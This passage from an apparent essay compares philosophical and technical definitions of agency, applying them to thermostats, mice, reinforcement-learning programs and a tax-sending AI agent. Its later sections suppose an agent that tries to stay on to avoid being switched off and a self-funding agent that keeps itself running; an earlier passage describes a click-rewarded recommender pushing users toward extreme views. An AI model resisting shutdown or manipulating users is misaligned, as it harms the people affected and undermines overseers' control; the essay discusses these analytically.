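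All this assumes that the mouse knows about the changes. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting it in the same grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier trials. A change to a mechanism then has to last through all the trials, and the experimenter looks at what the mouse does once it has settled into a habit. If somebody moves the cheese once after that, the mouse will go right as usual, but this is no evidence against its being an agent.

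### The reversed heater

With the heater reversed, the room cools from 19.4 to 19 and then 18 degrees, and the relay stays closed because the reading never reaches the upper threshold of 20.5. The feedback loop remains, but it now increases the error.

The thermostat can compensate for an open window with the same rule, because turning on the heater still warms the room. If the heater were reversed, the thermostat's own action would have the opposite effect, and only a new rule would help. On the feedback view, compensating for the window is enough to give the thermostat a little agency, but on the adaptation view it would have to adjust to the reversed heater.

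Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the reversed heater would probably have built the thermostat differently, simply by swapping "on" and "off" in two lines of the rule. So the thermostat fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with the process that created it.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives rewards and adjusts its parameters to earn more. If we trained such a program on the original mouse task, it would learn to head right. If we then froze its parameters and moved the cheese, it would keep heading right and succeed 30% of the time. If we moved the cheese before training, it would learn to head left instead. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but not, "in general", the policy it produces. By this standard,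 AlphaGo's policy network isn't an agent, because with its parameters frozen it would keep playing for more territory even if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. It is clearly an agent by Orseau and colleagues' method.

### Fixed weights and changing behaviour

A language model's parameters, or weights, also normally stay the same while it works. The tax agent still changed course without retraining when the mail server rejected its message.

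A mouse might have one unchangeable rule, which is to head in whichever direction has led to cheese more often lately and occasionally try the other. If the cheese moves from the right to the left, the mouse will soon start heading left. An appendix to "Discovering Agents" covers a similar case, a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The policy in the second round depends on the choice and reward in the first. When Kenton and colleagues merge the two rounds into one graph, an arrow runs from the way rewards work to the policy, so the bandit algorithm counts as an agent even though its code can stay the same throughout.

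A frozen policy that sees only its present surroundings therefore fails, while one that also takes in the results of its earlier actions can pass. The tax agent does take in these results, because the harness adds each one to the model's next input. But the verdict depends on what we treat as one round. The agent's way of choosing changes between rounds if a round is a single tool call, but stays the same if a round is the whole errand and the agent starts each one with no memory of the last. Roman Leventov makes a related objection in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents*. He argues that people and other agents that can reflect may switch policy after a single event, so it is risky to assume that policies stay fixed within a round.

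Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. This is a good question to ask about a frozen model, which might adapt to a rejected email but not to a mail tool that reports success but sends nothing.

Some recent systems are designed to adapt while their weights stay frozen. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), an agent has a small set of adjustable numbers that serve as its "belief" about how its surroundings respond. It compares the predicted results of its past actions with the actual results, adjusts the belief to reduce the error, and feeds the new belief to its policy. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues' definition requires. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) describes a frozen world model that changes its predictions after receiving examples of random actions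 and their results in a new environment. A world model only predicts, so the definition could apply only if the model were part of a system that acts. Engineers of language-model agents treat where adaptation happens as a design choice. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares fourteen methods, four of which change only the text the model receives, two only its weights, and eight both.

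*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and splits it into three abilities. An agent has to generate actions toward an objective, model how those actions lead to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that model changes. The adaptation can happen without any change to the system's weights, but it has to maintain or improve performance, so a system that merely starts behaving at random doesn't qualify.

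A stricter proposal does require the rule itself to change. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. The first has no memory, the second has memory but a fixed rule, and in the third the rule changes with the system's own activity:

output = current rule applied to the input

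next rule = *G*(current rule, output)

Only the third class can include agents. But *G*, the procedure for updating the rule, is fixed. We could equally well describe the changing rule as part of the system's memory and *G* as part of a larger fixed rule, and the system would then belong to the second class. The paper's examples also suggest that the classes are hard to separate. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" in the first class and "Bang Bang thermostats", another name for the same kind of device, in the second.

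Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on a frame, because that would make it a property of somebody's perspective and not of the system. But their classes seem to depend on a frame too, since someone has to decide what counts as rule and what counts as memory. Their condition is also easier to meet than Kenton and colleagues' in one respect, because an electronic component meets it if its sensitivity changes with its own past activity, even if the change is unrelated to the effects of its output. They claim only that the condition is necessary for agency, so the component need not be an agent.

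### Whether to count the designer

Kenton and colleagues think that identifying goal-directed behaviour often requires considering how a system was created, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. Tom Everitt, a co-author, put this more strongly in the comments on zac_kenton's online summary of the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents* (2022). He wrote that the thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers, much as a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution.

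If the designer's choices count, many objects qualify as agents. In another of the paper's examples, a modeller draws a graph with only two variables, a finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the makers would have produced a different thermometer, so the procedure labels the thermometer a decision aimed at correct readings. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since someone decided to make that kind of thermometer. But by the same reasoning, a chair is a decision aimed at comfortable sitting. Leventov objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that it is strange to call a system combined with its own creation process an agent.

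Everitt suggested a better way to put the distinction, in which "proper agents" are agentic in themselves, as people are, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called this idea half-developed, but we need it to ask whether the thermostat or the tax agent is itself an agent, rather than whether the people behind it are.

The creation process still matters for safety. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system rewarded for clicks might push users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Everitt and other co-authors had earlier proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their graph suggested that the system would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that if the developers built the user model from past click data,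 the data already reflect how people's opinions shifted after seeing recommendations. If people reacted differently, the data would differ, and so would the predicted clicks and the trained policy. The system as a whole therefore adapts to the way it influences people, which nobody would discover by studying only the finished policy.

### Experimenting on real systems

Ryan Carey, a co-author of earlier work on causal models of incentives, doubted that the definition could pick out agents in the physical world. In a reply to the online summary, he pointed out that the method works once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but nature doesn't come divided that way. He suspected that there is no objectively right answer to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save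 its queen. Everitt answered that repeated rounds provide a natural division, as in the bandit example. This works well for a mouse in a maze, but less well for anything that happens only once.

Leventov questioned the experiments themselves, arguing that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it or observe it separately. Everitt agreed that there is no "magical algorithm" for listing all the agents in an environment. He valued the definition mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which makes it clearer what people are arguing about.

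The experiment is fairly practical for both thermostats and agentic operating systems. Reversing a heater takes only a screwdriver and some care. In an agentic operating system, a developer can change what a tool does, for example by making "send" save a draft, and then see whether the agent finds another way to send the message. If the agent carries on as before, it may be unable to adapt, or it may not have noticed the change. People are easier to test because we can tell them what has changed, and the same may be true of language models.

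Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best available option in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to set any mechanism in any way. The procedure also gets some cases wrong, such as when a person and a robot work toward exactly the same goal and it merges them into one agent.

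### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Under the causal definition, a system either is an agent or is not. Matt MacDermott and Everitt, who both worked on that definition, later helped develop a measure that comes in degrees, presented in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The researchers also wanted to do without mechanism nodes. They showed that the earlier procedure finds an agent in a graph of a mouse that includes these nodes, but finds none in a graph of the same mouse that leaves them out.

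Their measure compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other that it pursues a particular goal with some level of skill. For each level of skill, they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its pursuit of the goal. They then pick the level that predicts best. A prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the system did, and the system's goal-directedness is the difference between the two average scores.

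In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it walks toward the cheese 80% of the time. The random prediction gives each move a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The best goal-based prediction gives the move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8 and scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

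These scores measure evidence. Over ten separate trials, the 80% mouse would collect about 1.9 points, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 in favour of the goal over chance. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so a score of 3 may be impressive in a short task but poor in a long one.

For the thermostat, the measure gives nearly the opposite result from the causal test. If we take only readings outside the dead band and set the goal as a room as close as possible to 20 °C, the thermostat picks the better of its two options every time and scores the full 0.69 per decision. With the heater reversed, it picks the worse option every time and still scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues' measure counts reliably defeating a goal as equally strong evidence that the behaviour is no accident. They mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

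The score measures behaviour only under the observed conditions, which MacDermott and colleagues call its primary drawback. They suggest that measuring it again after changing the environment might separate real goals from apparent ones, which would bring back the main idea of the causal definition. For a thermostat, a fall from 0.69 to −0.69 after the rewiring would reveal its failure to adapt.

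They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge, a goal in the top right corner and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score of the best policy fell too, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. But when the method had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had.

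That result points to the most serious criticism. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each goal can be made more specific without end, and the same behaviour may fit many versions. They conclude that such measures show how well a model fits a system but cannot reveal an objective property of that system. MacDermott and colleagues concede that almost any result is possible with the wrong variables, and that every policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to perform exactly the actions it performs. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful.

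Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is weaker. They argue that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. The measure scores both zero, which seems right for a measure of evidence, because nothing the mouse does there could show what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a later method by Everitt and other researchers that first measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses those abilities for a given task. This helps distinguish a mouse that doesn't want the cheese from one that can't reach it.

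One way to try to settle the matter is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't store goals in any uniform way, though they allow that the fault may lie with the program. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse that has learned to find cheese is perhaps aware only of looking for something yellow.

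## The view that an agent must have aims of its own

On the own-aims view, a device is not an agent just because it adapts well. Suppose a thermostat could detect that somebody had reversed its heater, swap "on" and "off" in its own rule and bring the room back to 20 °C. It would pass the adaptation view's test, but its owner would still have chosen the temperature, and it would not matter to the thermostat whether the room reached it.

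This view has two versions, which often agree about a case for quite different reasons. The version in the philosophy of action starts from an adult human and defines an agent as something that can act for reasons. The biological version starts from a single cell and defines an agent as something that has needs and acts to meet them. The two versions can disagree about a bacterium, which has needs but presumably no reasons, or about a clever enough machine, which might have reasons without needing anything.

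### Acting for a reason

A person's arm may go up because she raises it or because somebody pulls it with a string. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a "standard theory" of the difference, according to which a movement is an intentional action if the person's own mental states cause it in the right way.

Donald Davidson gave the theory its classic form in 1963. He held that a reason combines a desire (or some other favourable attitude) with a belief that a certain action will satisfy it. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of someone who opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it would help. Such a reason shows why the action seemed worth doing to the agent. Davidson added that the reason must also cause the action. Someone might want fresh air but open the window only to shout at a neighbour, in which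 case her wish for air is a reason she didn't act on.

Davidson himself saw a problem with "in the right way". A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realises that he could let go, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what was missing.

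A thermostat is easy to fit into this pattern. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the device closes its switch because it "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it. But Davidson thought that beliefs come only in large networks. Believing that a room is cold requires many other beliefs about rooms and temperatures, so he would have rejected McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has three beliefs. He later argued that belief requires language, which rules out dogs as well. A language model does produce language, but Davidson also thought that words get their meaning from speakers' interactions with one another and with a shared world.

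Harry Frankfurt objected to causal theories in 1978, arguing that whether a movement is an action depends on what is going on while it happens rather than on what caused it. On his account, a movement is purposive if something is ready to correct it when it goes off course, and it is an action if the creature itself guides it. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls, but she is guiding the car as long as she is prepared to steer or brake. When her pupils widen in the dark, a mechanism inside her guides the movement, so it is not her action. Other animals can act too. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them by pulling threads tied to them.

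Frankfurt's account comes close to the feedback view, and it explains why the climber didn't act, since his grip was not under his guidance. But it doesn't obviously make the thermostat an agent. The thermostat's mechanism corrects the temperature much as a mechanism in the eye adjusts the pupil, but there is no larger creature whose guidance this could be. Frankfurt's difficulty is explaining when a mechanism's guidance counts as the whole creature's.

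Michael Bratman added in the 1980s that desires and beliefs alone don't explain how people get anything done over days or weeks. People also form intentions, which he understood as commitments. Someone who has decided to take the morning train to a conference doesn't reconsider every hour. Her decision gives her new problems to solve, such as how to reach the station, and rules out conflicting options, such as a breakfast meeting. Bratman thought that any creature with limited time to think needs such commitments, and in 1988 he helped design an architecture for computer agents around them.

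The tax agent seems to do something similar. Once it has settled on email, it looks for the accountant's address and doesn't consider sending the papers by post. Its commitment lasts as long as the plan stays in the text that the harness gives the model. A thermostat's relay comes closest to this when it keeps the heater running between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, but the thermostat never works out a further step from being in that state.

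### Dretske's thermostat

Fred Dretske worked on a problem that Davidson's theory raises. If nerve signals already explain why an arm goes up, it is unclear what the meaning of a belief could add. His solution distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, which Ludwig illustrates with the thermostat in his house. It turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 °F (20 °C). The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that somebody connected the thermostat to a heater, which explains why a fall in temperature leads to heating at all. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

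Dretske took reasons to be structuring causes that arise through learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks, the pellet tastes good, and a link forms between that state and pecking, partly because the state reliably accompanies red pellets. From then on the state has the function of indicating red pellets, so Dretske would say that the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it and pecks because of this belief.

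In his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske considered a thermostat with a bimetallic strip, two bonded metals that bend as they cool until they close a switch. The strip also controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature, and Dretske was willing to say that it represents the temperature. But an engineer gave the strip this job because of the link between its shape and the temperature, whereas the corresponding link in the bird changed the bird's own wiring. Because the thermostat has learned nothing, its heating is not an action. For the same reason, it is not an action when the flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske also discussed, change colour at the height of summer.

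Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not, and Butlin grants that the requirement needs more defence than he gives it. Ludwig objects that if somebody had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain her behaviour by her reasons, although she would have had almost no time to learn. He also points out that one belief can lead to almost any behaviour, depending on what else the person believes and wants. A man who believes that you have insulted him may do nothing, hit you or plot your downfall, so his belief can't be a state that learning has tied to one kind of movement. Ludwig's third objection is that Dretske's state already causes the movement by the time it has acquired its meaning, so the meaning seems to come too late to explain the movement. These are serious problems for a theory of belief, but they do less to weaken the idea that a system's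 own history can give it a goal, which is the part that Butlin applies to AI.

### Goals from learning

Dretske would not have welcomed the application of his account to AI. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial could come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned learning in artificial neural networks.

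If anything, Dretske's conditions admit too many machines. AlexNet, an influential 2012 program, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned from labelled examples to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state that accompanies pictures of pandas, much as the bird learned to peck. Yet AlexNet does not seem to be trying to achieve anything. Butlin's explanation is that its answers never affect which picture comes next, so it could not have learned to give one answer for the sake of what follows.

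DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games, did have to learn this. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the immediate change in the score, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that opening a door scores nothing and taking the treasure behind it scores 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first attempt, the estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5 and the estimate for opening the door stays at 0. On the second attempt, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The program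 now has a reason of sorts to open the door, namely that it leads to treasure.

Butlin thinks an agent's outputs must result from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how an output helps by affecting later inputs. In his view, such a process gives goals to the system as a whole. Natural selection gave the heart a function, pumping blood, but a heart has no goals. We can say that DQN has a goal because its outputs exist because they contribute to the score over a whole game.

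| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | It has learned nothing |
| Robot programmed to cross one particular maze | No | Its moves are instrumental, but it didn't learn them |
| AlexNet | No | It learned, but not from the later effects of its outputs |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
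| DQN | Yes | It learned to choose moves for what they lead to |
| DQN with its learning switched off after training | Yes | Its moves still result from that learning |
| Copy trained only to imitate DQN's moves | No | Its own training ignored what the moves lead to |

Kenton and colleagues would disagree with Butlin about two of these. They count the slot-machine program, a bandit algorithm, as an agent, but they generally don't count DQN with its learning switched off. Their criterion is whether the system would change how it acts, while Butlin's is how it came to act that way.

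The last row of the table is the hardest to accept, because DQN and its copy could make the same moves in every game, and an observer using Orseau and colleagues' method could not tell them apart. Butlin accepts the conclusion in that row, just as he accepts that a perfect replica of a human adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. A critic such as Ludwig would see this as a good reason to reject the theory.

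Language models that have learned only to predict text belong in the same category as AlexNet. During training, GPT-3's guess at the next word had no effect on the words that followed. When the model later writes text, each word becomes part of the next input, but the model never learned to choose words for that effect. Further training can change the classification. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI improved by reinforcement learning from people's judgements of its replies, but he doesn't classify it. The answer seems to depend on whether we count each word as an output, in which case the model learned to choose words for their effect on later inputs, or only the whole reply, in which case its training was something like the slot machine example.

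The models behind current AI agents are a clearer case, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning on long tasks in which the model calls tools, receives results and earns a reward for success. By Butlin's standard, the tax agent is probably an agent. But its training gives it at most a general goal, such as completing the kind of task that earned rewards. This leaves open whether it also has the goal that the user typed this morning.

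### Owning a reason

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, draws on Butlin's account but sets a stricter standard for acting for reasons. In a later paper, Butlin argued that a reinforcement learning system acts for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to work out which action is best. Dung replies that this is only a kind of control. The brain may calculate outcomes in a similar way when it moves a muscle, but the person can't reflect on those calculations, so they are hardly her reasons.

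Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons of its own if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons. By beliefs he means states that the system can combine flexibly with one another and with different motives, and can revise given new evidence. Reflecting means treating a reason as a reason, and then endorsing or rejecting it. Dung doesn't require consciousness, but he leaves open whether anything unconscious could meet these conditions, and whether a system could have reasons of its own in some simpler way. He counts humans, and perhaps intelligent animals, as meeting the conditions. He thinks some present or near-future reinforcement learning systems might have the beliefs, but they would still need the capacity to reflect.

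Dung treats the ability to act for reasons as only one of five dimensions of agency, so a system that lacks it may still be an agent to some degree. Another dimension, autonomy, bears more directly on where goals come from. At the lowest level, a system is autonomous if it can start its own activity. ChatGPT doesn't act until somebody sends it a prompt, whereas a game-playing program keeps going by itself. By this standard, a thermostat is arguably more autonomous than ChatGPT, since it turns on the heater without anyone asking.

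To be highly autonomous, a system must learn enough to develop behaviour and goals that its designer didn't intend. A cat meets this requirement because it acquires new preferences over its life. The standard is awkward for AI because a model that acquired an unwanted goal through faulty training would be better evidence of autonomy than one that turned out exactly as its developers hoped.

### Needs as the source of aims

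In *Agency* (2026), Pacherie observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. The biological version starts with those simpler forms. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for even a minimal agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by its own norms.

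Abel and colleagues started from this definition to argue that somebody has to choose where a system's boundary lies. Barandiaran and colleagues deny this for living things. If every boundary needed an observer to draw it, they argue, the observer's own boundary would need a second observer, and so on without end. A cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary, because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that keeps those reactions together. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom they quote, wrote that people accord an identity to an artefact, whereas a living thing owns its identity.

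Being the source of an interaction is harder to define. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a bird soaring on the wind as passive because the energy comes from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues disagree, since the bird uses slight movements of its wings to exploit the wind. Nor do they think that statistics about what influences what will always settle the matter, because somebody who dives off a cliff follows almost the same path as somebody who falls. They suggest instead that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction:

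d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. The first two equations treat them symmetrically, with each affecting the other under some set of background conditions. The third, which holds only at certain times, breaks this symmetry by making a change in some of those conditions, *p*, depend on the system's own state. The diver's leg muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

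Their remaining condition is that the system can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues use several biological cases to show why all three conditions are necessary:

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Serves a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water passing into a cell by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
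| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply to the particular interaction. The kitten is not the agent of its own warming, though it may be an agent when it chases a ball.

Barandiaran and colleagues base the norms on self-maintenance because they want standards that hold for the system itself, not just for an observer. A stone lasts by doing nothing, but a bacterium is a network of reactions that depend on one another and on food from outside. If the bacterium swims the wrong way for long enough, it dies, so there is a right way for it to swim, whatever anyone else wants from it. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintenance in protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to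 human autonomy.

A thermostat arguably satisfies the activity condition, since its relay changes how the heater and the room interact. It fails the other two because a factory made it, its parts stay together when somebody unplugs it, and nothing happens to it if the room stays at 12 °C. A human body uses much the same feedback logic to hold its temperature at about 37 °C, but it is likely to die if it cools to 25 °C.

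The theory has trouble with borderline cases. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tried to express parts of it mathematically. He identified individuals as patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, reasoning that half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. But soap bubbles also have this property. Biehl then defined action and perception but left others to define the pursuit of goals, the part on which the own-aims view most depends. Barandiaran and colleagues are unsure how to treat a reflex, which benefits an organism but runs independently of the rest of it.

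A self-maintenance criterion can also count surprising things as agents. The biologist Michael Levin has argued that even a memory can be an agent, and a traumatic memory does preserve itself against a person's efforts to suppress it. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite this as an example of how much such notions of agency can differ from everyday human deliberation.

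Yet the biological version excludes most of the machines that Butlin admits. Barandiaran and colleagues reject, as models of agency, systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside, and DQN's game score is such a function. In 2024, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros reached a similar conclusion about language models, comparing ChatGPT to a library that talks. They argued that a language model's activity neither produces the model nor directly affects it, and that the model generates no norms or goals of its own. They thought it also partly fails the condition about activity, because it doesn't start and sustain its interaction with the world.

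### Goals from other people

An accountant's assistant who sorts a client's tax papers also gets the goal from someone else. If that disqualifies the tax agent from being an agent, it seems to disqualify the assistant too.

Even her deeper goals don't all originate with her. Nobody chooses to feel hungry, and parents, teachers and advertisers shape many later desires. A desire also doesn't belong to someone just because it is inside her. In 1971, Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him, and who feels helpless when it does. So the outside origin of its goal can't disqualify the tax agent. Whether the tax agent qualifies depends on how that goal fits with the rest of the system.

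On the reasons version, the assistant makes the errand her own because she has a reason to take it on, such as wanting her wages, liking the client or caring about doing the job well. These aims also allow her to refuse, for example if the client asks her to hide some income. The tax agent has something comparable. Its developers trained it to help users and to decline certain requests, so an errand becomes its goal only because of dispositions it had before the user typed anything. It got those dispositions from its developers, much as the assistant's parents shaped hers through her upbringing.

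Dung's requirement is a better place to look for a difference. A language model can write a persuasive paragraph about why it should help people, but this counts as reflection only if the considerations in the paragraph affect what the model does, just as Davidson required a reason to cause the action it explains. Dung suggests combining a system's stated reasoning with methods for tracking its internal representations. If researchers found that the model acted the same way whatever it concluded about its reasons, the paragraph would not count as reflection.

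The biological version doesn't rule out borrowed goals either. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from society, provided that the individual internalises them and that success or failure affects her in some way, for instance by changing her social identity. The assistant may lose her job or her reputation for being careful if she loses the papers. If the tax agent loses them, the loop ends as it would have after a success, and the model's parameters stay the same. Failures in training did change the parameters, but the training process made those changes to improve the model's results, and the model had nothing to maintain by avoiding failure.

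### Machines that keep themselves running

Barandiaran and colleagues don't think an agent has to be alive. The processes that sustain one another could be habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions, so a machine could in principle be an agent.

A designer could give a thermostat a battery gauge and a rule that dims its display when the charge is low. The device would then help to keep itself running, but only by holding to a second target that the designer chose. A software agent with the instruction "stay online" would be in the same position. If somebody deleted the instruction, the agent would go on with its other work, and staying online would no longer be one of its targets. Both systems imitate self-maintenance. Another agent might try to stay on without any such instruction, because it couldn't finish sending the tax documents if someone switched it off. Survival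 would then be a subgoal of the errand, which reverses the order found in a bacterium, where swimming serves survival.

An agent would be a harder case if it did paid work online, spent the income on its own server and stopped running when the money ran out. The work would depend on the server, the server on the payments and the payments on the work, and none would last long without the others. The agent would also need electricity and data centre staff, but a bacterium also depends on things it didn't make, such as sugar. If the agent learned to look for different work whenever its income fell, it would be regulating its interactions with the world in a way that kept it running. It is hard to find a condition in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition that this agent would clearly fail.

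The agent's existence can be at risk even if its code and parameters would still be on a disk after a bankruptcy, ready to run again. The definition concerns processes, not the material they leave behind, and freeze-dried bacteria can also be dormant for years and then revive. Somebody who still wants to exclude the agent could insist that it must build and repair its own parts. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno tie agency to metabolism in roughly this way, a restriction that Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately dropped.

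Even if the self-funding agent had needs, they would not make all its tasks equally its own. If a user hired it to sort tax documents, the fee would pay for its server, and the documents would matter to it much as a job matters to someone who works only for the money.

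## The view that agency is several abilities, each a matter of degree

The feedback, adaptation and own-aims views each propose one test for agency. On the profile view, a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another, so we learn more by asking which abilities it has, and how much of each, than by asking whether it is an agent.

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, both at the University of Michigan, set out seven such abilities in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They picture each system as a point in a seven-dimensional space and call its position an agential profile.

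### Seven abilities and how they fit together

One of their examples is an agent that a user asks to buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening. It can illustrate the whole list:

- Representation is the capacity to detect and represent the surroundings, the system's own state and the actions open to it. The agent has to keep track of which films are showing, how far it has got, and the fact that it can search listings and make payments.
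- Goal-directedness is the capacity to have or acquire goals and to spend resources on reaching them. It makes the agent's searching serve the purchase.
- Expectation combines the first two by giving each possible action an expected value. Suppose the user would rate one film 10 and another 6, but the first has only a 30% chance of free seats and the second 90%. Trying for the first is worth 3 and trying for the second 5.4.
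- Decision-making is the capacity to select an action, by expected value or some other criterion, and start it. The agent tries for the second film.
- Planning and self-monitoring allow a sequence of actions over time. The agent checks the times before it pays, and then checks that the payment went through.
- Learning is the capacity to notice that a result differs from what the system expected, and to revise the expectation. If the user complains about the film, the agent predicts her taste differently next time.
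- Autonomy is the capacity to use the other six more or less without outside control. The user doesn't have to tell the agent to read reviews.

Several of these abilities depend on others. A system can't value an action that it doesn't represent. A system that expects nothing can't be surprised, so it can't learn in Chai and Railton's sense. Learning also improves the expectations behind the next decision. Chai and Railton therefore call the seven abilities a "functional kind", meaning that together they let a system do a job that none of them could do alone, such as pursuing a goal over time as circumstances change.

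Autonomy can also strengthen learning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and according to its developers it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton conclude that a system with more freedom to act gets more feedback and can learn more from it. AlphaZero supports their conclusion, but only for board games, where the rules are fixed and losing does no harm.

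Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we remember its limits. The larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path, but it doesn't use anything it detects to get there. The vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room by wandering around and start up from time to time to check for dust. They rank the single nerve cell and the motion-sensitive light switch lowest, which only start one of a fixed set of responses. The thermostat ranks slightly above the light switch because it measures the result of its own action.

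### Four systems compared

The table below rates four systems on the seven abilities. The learning thermostat records when the household turns the dial and how quickly the room warms, so it can start the heating early. The chatbot has no tools and no memory of earlier conversations. The agent is the one that sends the tax documents. "Low" means the system has a trace of the ability, "medium" means it clearly has the ability but within narrow limits, and "high" means it has the ability across many kinds of situations.

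A dagger (†) marks a reason that comes from Chai and Railton or from *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. The other reasons are original to the table, and so are all the ratings, because neither paper uses these levels.

| Ability | Thermostat | Learning thermostat | Chatbot | Agent on an agentic operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
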